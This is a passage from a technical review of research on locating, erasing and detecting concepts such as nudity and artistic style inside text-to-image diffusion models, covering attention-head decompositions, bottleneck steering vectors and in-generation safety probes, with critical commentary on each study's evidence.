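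According to *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026), DAAM gives every head equal weight, whereas newer methods choose heads by scoring how strongly each one responds to a given concept. Like DAAM, these methods still produce a map of locations in the image.

### What the text adds

Bae and colleagues studied what the text adds at each location. They write the contribution of one head to the picture's features as

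$$\Delta z = A(z,c)\,c\,W_{OV},\qquad W_{OV}=W_VW_O,$$

where each row of *c* is the embedding of one token. *A(z,c)* contains the attention weights and forms what they call the query-key circuit. *W<sub>OV</sub>* is the output-value circuit, and because it is the same at every step, they could analyse it without generating a picture. (The division isn't perfectly clean. The keys also come from the text, so wording affects where the text acts as well as what it adds.)

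A standard technique, the singular value decomposition, breaks the matrix of each head into simple components:

$$W_{OV}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{T}.$$

Here *u<sub>i</sub>* is a direction in the space of text embeddings, *v<sub>i</sub>* is a direction in the head's output, and *σ<sub>i</sub>* is a strength. Each component adds *v<sub>i</sub>* to the head's output, multiplied by *σ<sub>i</sub>* and by how far the text points along *u<sub>i</sub>*. The *u*s are at right angles to one another, and so are the *v*s.

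To find the components that matter for a concept, Bae and colleagues average the token embeddings of each prompt in a pair, with and without the concept, into a single vector. They score every component by

$$\delta_i=\sigma_i\big(\langle\bar c_{\text{concept}},u_i\rangle-\langle\bar c_{\text{base}},u_i\rangle\big).$$

They then rank the components of all heads together by the size of *δ<sub>i</sub>*, select a top percentage *S*, and rescale the selected components:

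$$\tilde W_{OV}=W_{OV}+(\alpha-1)\sum_{i\in S}\sigma_i\,u_iv_i^{T}.$$

With *α* above 1 the concept becomes stronger. With *α* = 0 the components disappear, which Bae and colleagues call spectral nullification.

Invented numbers for a head with three components show how the scoring works. The middle columns give the projection of each prompt onto *u<sub>i</sub>*.

| Component | Strength *σ* | "a chair" | "a chair in Van Gogh style" | Size of score |
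|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Component 1 is the strongest, but it responds almost equally to both prompts and presumably helps to draw the chair. Component 2 has the highest score. Deleting it changes the head's output from (5.5, 1.8, 0.2) to (5.5, 0, 0.2) for the Van Gogh prompt, but only from (5.0, 0.2, 0.3) to (5.0, 0, 0.3) for the plain prompt.

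This differs from redirecting a keyword. In the earlier toy example, the keyword *t*<sub>1</sub> and the paraphrase *t*<sub>2</sub> both led to the visual vector *v*, and the anchor *t*<sub>3</sub> led to *a*. The matrix in that example is

$$W=v\,(t_1+t_2)^{T}+a\,t_3^{T}.$$

If *v* and *a* are at right angles, one component of this matrix has the text direction (*t*<sub>1</sub> + *t*<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and the output *v*. Comparing two prompts that differ only by the keyword identifies this component, and deleting it also removes the cat when the prompt uses the paraphrase. If the paraphrase had instead led to a separate vector at right angles to *v*, it would have had its own component, and its cat would have remained after the deletion. So if components found with one phrasing also matter for another, that is evidence that the phrasings share an output, provided the text encoder had not already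 given them similar embeddings.

### What the components contain

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, deleting the top 15% to 20% of components for a concept removed it from the pictures. Bae and colleagues also generated pictures with only those components. The components for Van Gogh and Picasso produced each painter's patterns without a scene, and those for neon light produced glowing edges and outlines. The components for nudity, however, produced complete human figures with their surroundings.

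When Bae and colleagues deleted the nudity components, the model produced clothed figures in some cases and empty scenes in others. A selective edit should produce a clothed figure, but an empty scene means the edit removed the person too. They conclude that content needs a more holistic representation than style does. Another reading is that the selection included components for people in general. The empty scenes give some support to the idea that the model assembles nudes from parts that ordinary pictures also need, at least at the level of these components.

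The selection is also fairly large. The percentage is of all components in all heads, so a 20% deletion removes a fifth of the components through which text can act on the picture. Two random sets of that size would share a fifth of their members. Bae and colleagues measured the overlap between concepts using 10% sets and found it fairly low, though higher for Van Gogh and Monet than for less similar concepts. They call the subspaces compact, but "limited" might be a better word.

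They next looked for words that match the nudity components. They averaged the embeddings with and without the concept, took the difference, kept only the part along the selected text directions, and compared this with all 49,408 tokens in CLIP's vocabulary. In the two heads that responded most, the nearest tokens included "nude", "naked" and "topless", along with less explicit words. The components therefore respond to a family of related words, and a filter for one keyword would miss the others. But the difference came from prompts about nudity, so it would probably be close to such words even before the selection. Comparing the tokens nearest the full difference with those nearest the selected part would show how much the selection adds.

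The same concern applies to a plot of the heads' outputs, in which prompts with and without the concept formed separate clusters before the deletion and overlapping ones afterwards. The procedure deletes the components in which the two kinds of prompt differ most, so the clusters were almost certain to overlap. The change in the pictures is much better evidence than this overlap.

### Prompts that avoid the name

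A harder test is whether these components also matter for prompts that were not used to find them. Bae and colleagues deleted the top 20% of nudity components in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran the model on I2P and on several sets of prompts that other researchers had built to defeat safeguards. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which NudeNet detected nudity. RECE extends UCE. According to *Empty SPACE*, it looks for inputs that still bring the concept back and repeats the edit on them.

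| | I2P | One adversarial set | Mean of three other adversarial sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 25.03 | 97.89 | 62.85 |
| UCE | 8.06 | 22.11 | 33.39 |
| RECE | 4.24 | 10.53 | 18.54 |
| Spectral nullification | 4.24 | 41.05 | 14.86 |

The I2P percentages all correspond to whole numbers of pictures out of 943, so Bae and colleagues apparently used about a fifth of the full set. If so, nudity fell from 236 pictures to 40, an 83% reduction. I2P includes explicit prompts, but they probably don't account for the whole reduction. They would have had to produce at least 196 of the original 236 nudes, and implicit prompts predominated in the sample that Wu and colleagues examined. At least some of the components that respond to "nude" therefore seem to matter for prompts without the word. Separate scores for explicit and implicit prompts would show whether they do.

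The adversarial results limit this conclusion. On one set, nullification left nudity in 41% of the pictures, about twice as many as UCE and four times as many as RECE. Two variants of that set gave the same ranking. Even with a fifth of the components removed, the rest could still produce nudes in many cases. On the three other sets, nullification did better than both UCE and RECE, although its lead over RECE on the smallest set seems to be a single picture out of 142.

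RECE's success on the difficult set is unsurprising, because it edits the model against inputs that bring the concept back. UCE's success is more surprising, because it erases only the phrases on a list. UCE may succeed because it edits the keys as well as the values, and so also changes where text acts, which nullification does not. The difficult prompts may also use text directions outside the selected fifth. We can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is right.

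Bae and colleagues also don't report a control in which they delete a random 20% of the components. Removing a fifth of the text's influence at random might reduce nudity somewhat, particularly for prompts that only hint at it. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because their pictures show scenes that stay the same apart from the concept, but it could account for part of the reduction on I2P.

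The components pass the causal test and probably much of the test of sharing, but we can't conclude from them that the network represents nudity apart from text. Bae and colleagues found them by comparing texts, and each *u<sub>i</sub>* is a direction in the space of text embeddings. The components also lie on the only path by which the prompt reaches the picture in these models, so deleting them would remove a concept that came from the prompt whether or not later layers had their own representation of it.

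The results also fit a simpler explanation, in which the merging happens in the text encoder. The encoder may give an art-related prompt an embedding that partly points in the same direction as "nude", so the components respond to both. One could test this by checking whether the 40 remaining nudes came from the prompts with the smallest projections onto the deleted directions. If they did, the shared pattern would come largely from the encoder.

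### Larger models and joint attention

A fifth of the components may not be enough in a larger model. *Empty SPACE* reports that the key and value matrices grow from 19 million parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 340 million in SDXL, and that closed-form edits become less effective. After UCE was used to erase Van Gogh's style from SDXL, a classifier still recognised it in 86% of the pictures. The paper's explanation is that information about a concept is spread across the larger matrices. Its own method, which forces most of the edited weights to zero, reduced the figure to 72%, but recognition of Picasso's style also fell, from 100% to 58%. The edit damaged Picasso's style more than Van Gogh's, which suggests that concentrating an edit in fewer weights doesn't necessarily make it more selective.

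Newer models also have a different structure. Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, find that the few erasure methods adapted to transformers either miss harmful content or erase too much. In FLUX, text tokens and image tokens have their own queries, keys and values, but the model joins them into one sequence before computing attention:

$$Q=[Q_I;Q_T],\qquad K=[K_I;K_T],\qquad V=[V_I;V_T].$$

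Image patches can attend to text as before, and text tokens can also attend to image patches. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) points out that the text embeddings therefore change from block to block, unlike in a U-Net. This complicates the method of Bae and colleagues, who could score every component from the encoder's output alone because every layer of the U-Net received the same embeddings. In FLUX, the text vectors that reach block 10 already depend on the noise and the partly formed image, so the scores would have to come from running the model.

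The distinction between where text acts and what it adds still seems useful. In *Uni-AdaVD*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) swapped parts of the attention computation between a cat picture and a dog picture in FLUX. Swapping the values turned one animal into the other, while swapping the keys changed little. This is a single illustrated example, and in joint attention some of the values belong to image tokens. If those were swapped too, the change came partly from the other picture and not only from its text.

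In the same paper, Zhou and colleagues also tested which tokens carry a concept by setting the values to zero either at the words of the prompt or at the end-of-text tokens that follow them. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, zeroing the values at the words removed Snoopy, but zeroing them at the end-of-text tokens was more effective for removing nudity. They attribute this to CLIP's text encoder, in which each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so meaning accumulates towards the end. Neither method worked reliably in FLUX, which gets its token embeddings from T5, where tokens exchange information in both directions.

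This helps explain why Chen and colleagues found no single token that carried an implied concept. It also suggests that Bae and colleagues were right to average over tokens instead of scoring the word itself. In a short prompt, most of the 77 positions come after the last word, so an average over all 77 would come mostly from the positions where Zhou and colleagues found nudity.

### Locating concepts in transformer blocks

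Other researchers ask which blocks of a transformer bring a concept into the picture. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, combine the two halves of attention in one measure. The contribution of text token *j* to image patch *i* in a given block is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\lVert\sum_h \text{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\,v^{h}_{j}\,W^{h}_{O}\Big\rVert_2,$$

which is large only if the patch attends to the token and the token has something substantial to add. They average this over patches and prompts for the tokens that name a concept, and rank the blocks. To test the ranking, they generate a picture from "the Batman walking through a desert" but give the highest-ranked blocks the text for "a character walking through a desert". If those blocks matter, Batman should disappear and the desert should remain.

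The number of blocks this takes depends on the model and the concept. In PixArt-α, which has 28 blocks and uses ordinary cross-attention, replacing the text in four blocks removed about 80% of the painters' styles tested. Picasso's style took six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about twelve. In FLUX, famous characters, places and people depended on fewer blocks than animals did. This variation is evidence against a single location that stores all concepts, but each concept could still have its own pattern across several blocks.

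The ranking starts from tokens that name the concept, so it shows where the name affects the image. It can't show whether an implicit prompt, which has no such tokens, works through the same blocks. Zarei and colleagues' dataset includes 50 safety-related targets, such as a naked woman, but those prompts also name the content.

Blocking attention to text may not remove all of the prompt's influence in FLUX. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) note in *DifFRACT* that a CLIP summary of the whole prompt also adjusts the scale and offset of the activations in each block. They traced how individual features inside the model influence one another and found influence running from image to text as well as from text to image. Over successive steps, the computation came to depend less on the prompt and more on the picture. They found this shift in two versions of FLUX and a shift in the same direction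 in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Late in the process, the text vectors may therefore contain information about a nude that is already forming, so a component in the text stream that responds at that stage could be responding to the picture.

Z-Image goes further and uses the same query, key and value matrices for text and image tokens. When Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Z-Erase*, located the token for a concept and blocked all attention to it, the concept disappeared, but a slight change to the wording brought it back. Ordinary erasure methods did worse and reduced the pictures to noise, because every change to the weights for text also changed the weights for images. The solution in *Z-Erase* is to apply the change to text tokens only:

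$$H'=HW+S_T\,H\,\Delta W,$$

where *H* contains all the tokens, Δ*W* is the learned change, and *S<sub>T</sub>* is a matrix that sets the contribution of image tokens to zero. This protects the pictures but also confines the erasure to the text side. For the question of a shared representation, the more interesting possibility lies in what this method avoids. Since text and image tokens pass through the same value matrix, one could find components from pairs of prompts, as Bae and colleagues did, and then test whether they also respond to image tokens that show the concept.

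### Autoregressive generators

Some recent models, instead of removing noise, predict the picture as a series of discrete codes, starting with a very coarse version and moving to finer ones. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach of Zarei and colleagues to two such generators, Infinity and HunyuanImage-3.0. They scored every combination of layer, scale and position in the picture by how much it draws from the concept's tokens, then replaced the text with a neutral version at the top 5%.

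This study includes the control missing from the work on spectral components. In Infinity, intervening on the top 5% of combinations lowered an automatic score for how well the image matched the target concept from 0.284 to 0.185, while the score for the background barely changed, from 0.312 to 0.311. Intervening on a random 5% lowered the target score only to 0.252 and reduced the background score more, to 0.264. Intervening on the bottom 5% had almost no effect. The selected combinations therefore matter specifically for the concept, at least when the prompt names it.

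Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the top 5% overlapped across prompts. For nudity, the sets from different prompts overlapped by 81%, measured as the combinations in common divided by all those in either set. The overlap with the sets for other concepts was 5%, compared with the 2% to 3% expected by chance. But every prompt contained the concept's own tokens, and the scores measured attention to those tokens. We would expect high agreement when the same word appears in different sentences, so we can't tell from this result whether a description that doesn't name the concept would produce the same top 5%.

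On I2P, where many prompts lack the word, the intervention reduced NudeNet's detections from 211 to 55 in Infinity and from 652 to 80 in HunyuanImage-3.0. This may be transfer to implicit prompts, but it may also reflect a general weakening of the prompt's effect. About 95% of the intercepted signal was in the two coarsest scales, which determine what the picture will contain. If the method replaces an I2P prompt with a neutral phrase such as "a person" at those scales, it will weaken almost anything the prompt describes, nude or not. Results on ordinary captions suggest that this happens to some extent. Infinity's pictures matched those captions less well, and a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures rose from 29 to 52 (lower is better).

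## Directions in the network's bottleneck

Components found in cross-attention depend on the text, so the middle of the U-Net is a better place to look for a separate visual representation. The first half of the network shrinks the picture's features in stages to a coarse grid, and the second half enlarges them again. Skip connections carry finer detail directly from the first half to the second.

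Researchers call the activations at the bottleneck, the network's coarsest point, *h-space*. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, they form a grid of 8 by 8 positions, with 1,280 numbers at each. This grid has a lower spatial resolution than the latent but contains 81,920 numbers, five times as many.

### Why the bottleneck is a candidate

The idea comes from Kwon, Jeong and Uh's *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (2022), which studied separate generators for faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms, none of which take text. They trained a shift in the bottleneck activations to make one face smile, using CLIP to score the change. The same shift made other faces smile, and scaling it made the smile stronger or weaker. A single averaged shift worked at every step of the editing phase. A random shift of the same size changed the pictures very little. Kwon and colleagues warned that latent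 diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion might behave differently and needed their own study.

A network can also form visual patterns in its bottleneck without words. Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, trained a U-Net on 1.2 million photographs with no captions or labels. Its middle block changed least as they varied the noise. Some of that block's channels responded to only a few kinds of picture, including one that responded most to dogs' faces. But when the researchers grouped pictures by their average activations, the groups followed the general look of a scene more than the names of objects. Dogs, for example, were grouped by pose rather than breed. Even when the grouping started from the labelled classes, it moved away from them. So the bottleneck may be closer to the image than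 to the words, but its patterns needn't match the concepts a developer wants to erase.

Painters' styles seem to be readable in the bottleneck. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), the bottleneck activations for different artists' pictures formed separate clusters at all four noise levels tested. But *Latent Diffusion U-Net Representations Contain Positional Embeddings and Anomalies* reports that activations in Stable Diffusion's U-Net also encode position regardless of content, most strongly in the lower blocks.

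### Learning a vector for what the prompt leaves out

Early methods for finding directions needed either a trained classifier or a person to interpret the results. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), for example, used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways activations vary but not what they mean. In *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) developed a method that starts from any concept the model can already draw.

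Take "running" as the concept. The model generates pictures from "a running dog", and the program adds noise to them. The frozen network then has to predict this noise with only "a dog" as its prompt. The pictures show running, but the prompt no longer mentions it. Training adjusts a single vector *v*, which the program adds to the bottleneck activations, to make up for the missing information:

$$v^*=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t^{+},\,t,\,\tau(y^-);\,v\big)\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

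Here *z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup>* is a noisy picture made with the full prompt, and *y<sup>−</sup>* is the prompt without the concept. This is the ordinary training loss, but training changes only *v*. The same *v* is used at every step. The program adds it to the bottleneck activations while making a new picture. In Li and colleagues' examples, a vector for running learned from dogs also produced pictures of cats and people running.

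For safety, they learned a vector for the absence of sexual content. They generated pictures of people with a negative prompt (text that guidance steers the picture away from), then trained the vector on those pictures without the negative prompt. They made a second vector against violence in the same way and added the two. The table shows the percentage of pictures from I2P prompts that NudeNet or Q16 flagged.

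| | All of I2P | Sexual category |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 41 | 38 |
| With the vectors | 27 | 22 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 20 | 15 |
| With the vectors | 16 | 9 |
| ESD | 32 | 18 |
| With the vectors | 27 | 13 |

The vectors alone reduced harmful content less than Safe Latent Diffusion did, but adding them to either Safe Latent Diffusion or ESD reduced it further. Li and colleagues learned new vectors for ESD's edited weights, so the improvement on ESD doesn't show that a direction from the original model survived erasure. Injecting the original model's directions into the erased model would test that.

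Subtracting a vector for sexual content worked less well than adding a vector for its absence. On the sexual category, subtraction lowered the rate from 37% to 30%, while adding the absence vector lowered it to 22%. The two should have worked about equally well if nudity were a single direction that the network used in both senses. Li and colleagues suggest that subtraction pushes the activations in a direction that training never covered. Another possibility is that the absence vector mainly adds clothes and other features of harmless pictures, which would reduce nudity without acting on any representation of it.

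They also don't compare the safety results with those from a random vector of the same size. This comparison matters more for large vectors. As they added vectors for more kinds of content, fewer pictures counted as inappropriate, but quality fell and the pictures matched the prompt less closely. With the two vectors in the table, quality on ordinary captions stayed close to the original model's, so general damage probably doesn't explain most of the reduction in inappropriate pictures.

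### One vector, many prompts

The best evidence that a vector works across prompts comes from Li and colleagues' experiments on gender. They learned vectors for "male" and "female" from pictures of a generic person, then added one or the other at random while generating images from prompts for 36 professions. They scored imbalance from 0, when the two genders are equally common, to 1, when only one appears. The vectors lowered the average score from 0.68 to 0.17, compared with 0.22 for UCE, which edits each profession separately. Adding "successful" to the prompts raised UCE's score to 0.52, but the vectors' score only to 0.23.

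The effect varied widely by occupation. The imbalance fell from 0.92 to zero for doctors, but only from 1.00 to 0.80 for construction workers and from 0.92 to 0.72 for hairdressers. One vector therefore worked in many contexts, though some associations were too strong for it to remove.

Adding a "female" vector to pictures of doctors and lawyers has a similar effect on both, so the vector transfers between contexts, but the question of implicit prompts is whether two different descriptions of a woman produce the same pattern in the bottleneck. The I2P results come closer to showing this kind of sharing, since the vectors worked on prompts that people had written for other purposes. But a vector that adds clothes would work on almost any picture of a person, regardless of how the prompt had led to nudity.

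Li and colleagues also learned vectors from real photographs of faces, for concepts such as smiles and glasses. These vectors worked on pictures generated from text, so the procedure can learn a concept from images. Most of the photographs had the face in the centre, and the vectors carried this over into the new pictures too. In general, such a vector contains whatever the training pictures have in common that the prompt doesn't mention.

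### Concept reachability

Whether a direction exists may depend on the training data, which is hard to study in a model trained on billions of pictures. So Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, trained small models on data they controlled completely. Each picture showed one coloured shape partly covering another on a black background, with a caption such as "a red triangle behind a green square". There were three shapes and three colours, and the two colours in a picture always differed, which gave 54 combinations. The balanced dataset had 1,000 pictures of each.

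They compared three ways of getting a given combination: prompting for it, adding a learned vector to the prompt's embedding, and adding a learned vector to the bottleneck. They learned both vectors with the same kind of training that Li and colleagues used, on pictures that showed the target, and kept the network's weights frozen. *Reachability* is the share of generated pictures in which both shapes and both colours are right, as judged by trained classifiers that agreed with human labels on about 97% of a test set. Each result is an average over four models.

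On balanced data, prompting and steering the embedding both scored above 0.9. Steering the bottleneck did worse the more properties it had to change, possibly because the bottleneck vector has a fixed 8-by-8 layout, while the shapes appeared in varying places. A change to the embedding goes through cross-attention, which can apply it wherever a shape is forming. The weaker result is therefore evidence against steering the bottleneck with one constant vector, but not against the bottleneck representing these properties.

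Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues next made one property, such as a square in front, rare in the training pictures. Reachability fell slowly until about 1% of the pictures had the property, then sharply below that. When none had it, prompting failed, even though the models had seen many squares at the back. Steering the embedding still produced the right picture more than half the time.

They also trained models on data in which every blue shape at the back was a circle and every circle at the back was blue. Prompts couldn't separate the two properties, but steering could to a moderate extent, particularly through the embedding. However, when the researchers removed only one of the 54 combinations from the training data and left its parts well represented elsewhere, prompting for it usually worked.

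### Pictures that prompts don't reach

A model may be able to draw something that its prompts don't produce, because the generator accepts far more inputs than the text encoder outputs. In the notation *M = G ∘ τ*, the generator *G* may draw a square in front when given a certain embedding, even though the text encoder *τ* never produces that embedding from the caption. The learned vector supplies what the caption's embedding lacks.

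The vector contains information about the target, because training fitted its 5,120 numbers to pictures of squares in front. But the same vector had to work for shapes in different places, and the network's weights never changed, so the network must have supplied much of the ability to draw them. A failed prompt doesn't prove that every prompt would fail, and proving that would be very hard in Stable Diffusion, where people can describe a thing in countless ways.

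Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, saw such a gap appear during training. Their models learned from large red, large blue and small red circles, and were tested on drawing small blue ones. From about 6,000 training steps, adjusting the vector that describes the picture to the network produced them in every run. Ordinary prompting produced them from about 8,000 steps in some runs and never in others.

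Park and colleagues then took the module that processes the prompt from a fully trained model and put it into earlier versions of that model. In cases where the final model could draw the circles from a plain prompt, the earlier versions could now do so too, starting at about the point in training when the adjustments had begun to work. The network had apparently learned to draw small blue circles before it learned to connect the prompt to them. Erasing a keyword might remove only this connection and leave the network able to draw the concept. Neither study tested an erased model, and Park and colleagues' adjustments acted on the input, not the bottleneck.

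### Where every method fails

Captions mattered more than the number of pictures. In one experiment, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues left properties out of the captions but kept the pictures the same. Steering did better than prompting, but average reachability fell below 0.30 for every method when the captions mentioned fewer than two of the four properties. The models usually got the captioned properties right and chose the others more or less at random. They could still draw a red shape at the back, but neither a prompt nor a vector could reliably make them do so.

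The same happened with photographs of faces, whose captions normally gave the person's gender and whether they wore a hat. Leaving one of these out reduced accuracy to about 50%, and leaving out both reduced it to about 25%, which is what guessing would give. Even with full captions, all three methods sometimes scored close to zero when a property had never appeared in a given position during training.

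In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers steered only the embedding, using 200 pictures per concept. They report examples instead of accuracies. Steering improved pictures of beakers, a word that appears in about 52,000 training captions. It had much less effect on which way people walked. Only 431 captions contain "walking left", compared with more than three million that contain "walking". Some people in the generated pictures turned to the right, which none of the 200 pictures showed.

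These failures are evidence against a strong form of the shared visual representation, in which the network learns each concept from pictures alone and captions only name it. They don't rule out a weaker form, because Kadkhodaie and colleagues' network learned many visual patterns without captions, and similar patterns may exist in this network without forming one fixed direction for the colour of the shape at the back.

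It's also unclear how far results on simple shapes apply to unsafe content. Whether a shape is a square is clear-cut, but images of nudity share many visual elements with harmless images. The 1% threshold and the high accuracy on balanced data may therefore not hold for nudity.

### Responding to a vector and using it

A learned vector shows that the network responds to a certain change. It doesn't show that the network makes this change when it draws the concept from a prompt. Suppose that the amount of running in a picture is

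$$R=2h_1+h_2+e,$$

where *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> are two numbers in the bottleneck and *e* is what the text adds in later layers. The word "running" raises *h*<sub>1</sub> by 1 and *e* by 1, so *R* rises by 3. If we remove the word and look for a bottleneck vector that restores the 3, then (0, 3) works perfectly. Yet the network never changes *h*<sub>2</sub> when it draws a running dog. The real bottleneck has 81,920 numbers, which leaves much more room for such substitutes.

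*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that adding a vector to a language model's activations almost always produces an internal state that no prompt could produce. The proof doesn't cover image generators, but it shows why successful steering is weak evidence about how a model normally works.

A better experiment would start from activations that the network produces by itself. One would record the bottleneck activations *h* while the model draws the concept from its name, from descriptions that avoid the name, and from a starting image. Let *μ* be the average activation at the same step for similar pictures without the concept. One would then remove only the part of the difference that lies along the learned vector:

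$$h'=h-\big\langle h-\mu,\hat v\big\rangle\,\hat v,\qquad \hat v=\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

If the network normally uses this direction, removing it should make the concept disappear in all three cases and leave the rest of the picture intact. In the toy example, the removal would change nothing, because *h*<sub>2</sub> was never different. To show that the effect is specific, the experiment would also need changes of the same size along random directions and along vectors for unrelated concepts. If the concept remained, the network might represent it elsewhere, since skip connections and later cross-attention layers bypass the bottleneck.

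Li and colleagues subtracted a fixed vector for sexual content, which is a different test because it changes the activations whether or not the concept is present. *SCALEX* (2025) extracts directions in h-space directly from prompts, without training a vector, and these would be a useful comparison. If they aligned with the vectors learned from pictures, it would be more plausible that the network normally uses both.

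Newer image transformers have no bottleneck of this kind. *SHIFT* (2026) adds concept directions to a summary of the prompt or to the activations of text tokens inside the transformer. It adjusts their strength based on the prompt and, inside the transformer, also on a classifier's estimate of whether the concept is still present. This may be a practical way to suppress a concept, but the changes are on the text side, so their success can't show that the model has a separate visual representation of it.

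## Reading unsafe content from half-finished images

Adding a vector to the bottleneck changes the picture. Several newer safeguards change nothing in the generator and only read it while it works, using a *probe*. This is a small classifier that receives numbers from inside a network and predicts something about the output. The simplest probe computes a score

$$s=w\cdot h+b$$

from the activations *h*. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the offset *b* until unsafe pictures get high scores and safe ones get low scores, while the generator's own weights stay fixed.

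An accurate probe shows that a pattern is readable, but not that the generator uses it. A probe with many layers may even compute most of the pattern itself. For example, a large classifier can recognise cats from raw pixels, but this doesn't show that the pixels represent the concept "cat".

### The predicted noise

In-generation detection (IGD) checks for unsafe content using the noise that Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicts at step 5 of 50. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a five-layer classifier on this noise, using 1,400 prompts from I2P and 1,400 captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with one-sentence descriptions written by people. IGD classified 91% of new prompts from the same sources correctly, compared with 59% for the best of seven text filters. On adversarial prompts, which are built to slip past filters, the figures were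 94% and 73%, although IGD was not trained on any such prompts.

Accuracy exaggerates the difference because it depends on the threshold each detector uses to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. A version of IGD with three layers was right only 50% of the time, even though it ranked prompts slightly better than the final version. AUROC avoids this problem by measuring the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen unsafe prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. IGD still leads on this measure, but by much less. It scored 0.955 on the I2P prompts and 0.981 on the adversarial ones, while the best text filters scored 0.889 and 0.969.

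The labels are a bigger problem, because Yang and colleagues counted every I2P prompt as unsafe and every COCO caption as safe, whatever the picture showed. In the paper on another detector, Wukong, a vision-language model rated only 32% of the pictures made from I2P prompts as unsafe. IGD may therefore have learned to distinguish the kind of artwork people post in a Stable Diffusion gallery from ordinary snapshots. IGD also sorted prompts into eight classes, and recognised 94% of the harmless captions but no more than 67% of the prompts in any of the seven unsafe categories.

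IGD also scored 0.948 on 500 toxic prompts from the web forum 4chan. Earlier researchers had selected these prompts partly because their sentences resembled COCO captions, so IGD must detect more than the style of a prompt gallery. However, two of the text filters scored above 0.99 on the same prompts, so the wording alone was enough to identify them as toxic.

Yang and colleagues also compared the text encoder with the denoising network. They took sexual prompts from I2P and adversarial variants of them, and used t-SNE, which places similar items close together, to plot the prompt embeddings and the predicted noise. The embeddings of the two sets formed separate groups, while the predicted noise overlapped. This is some evidence that the phrasings converge in the denoising network and not in the encoder. But the embeddings may differ mainly in ways that the denoising network ignores. And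 if both sets lead to similar pictures, the predicted noise should overlap whether or not the network represents nudity.

### Activations from an early step

In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2026) had a language model write 7,640 prompts, each containing a term for something unsafe. They generated ten pictures per prompt from different starting noise, and a vision-language model labelled each picture, judging 54% unsafe. Since the same prompt often produced both safe and unsafe pictures, a probe trained on these labels can't rely on the wording alone.

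Wukong takes the activations *φ* from just before the last cross-attention layer of SDXL's U-Net, at step 10 of 50. It replaces the prompt with single words for the seven I2P categories, such as "violence", and swaps the usual roles in cross-attention, so that the words supply the queries and the patches of the picture supply the keys:

$$F=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W_K e)(W_Q\varphi)^T}{\sqrt d}\right)V.$$

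Here *e* contains the embeddings of the seven words, *W<sub>K</sub>* and *W<sub>Q</sub>* are the generator's frozen matrices, and *V* comes from *φ* through a new matrix. Each word therefore collects features mainly from the patches that match it best. Wukong trains further layers to turn these features into a probability for each category.

Wukong's AUROC was 0.955 on its own test prompts and 0.877 on I2P, compared with 0.783 and 0.818 for the best text filter. On three adversarial sets it scored between 0.83 and 0.92, while no text filter scored above 0.66. The text filters were at a disadvantage, because a filter that uses only the prompt has to give it the same score whichever picture results. Still, Wukong was trained on prompts that contained explicit terms, and it worked on prompts designed to avoid them. A pattern shared between phrasings should produce this kind of transfer.

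### A rough picture is already there

A much simpler explanation is that both detectors recognise a rough version of the picture. The latent at step *t* is a mixture of the finished latent *z*<sub>0</sub> and noise,

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where *ᾱ<sub>t</sub>* rises towards 1 as the picture forms. Replacing the true noise with the network's prediction and solving for *z*<sub>0</sub> gives a preview of the finished latent:

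$$\hat z_0=\frac{z_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The same equation shows that the predicted noise is, apart from scaling, the current latent minus a faint copy of this preview. A probe that reads latents, predicted noise or late activations may therefore just be an ordinary image classifier applied to a blurry picture. Such a classifier would handle unfamiliar phrasings well, and its success on adversarial prompts would not show whether the generator has an internal concept.

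Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, strengthened this objection by building a detector that openly works on pictures. For each generator, they fitted a linear map from the latent *z<sub>t</sub>* to a small picture,

$$\hat x_t=Wz_t+b,$$

so that it imitated the generator's own decoder. The resulting pictures are blurry and slightly wrong in colour, but recognisable. About 100 examples were enough to fit such a map, and the smallest map had only 12 parameters. Twelve weights are just enough to mix four latent channels into red, green and blue. At least in some generators, then, the latent is already close to a thumbnail of the picture.

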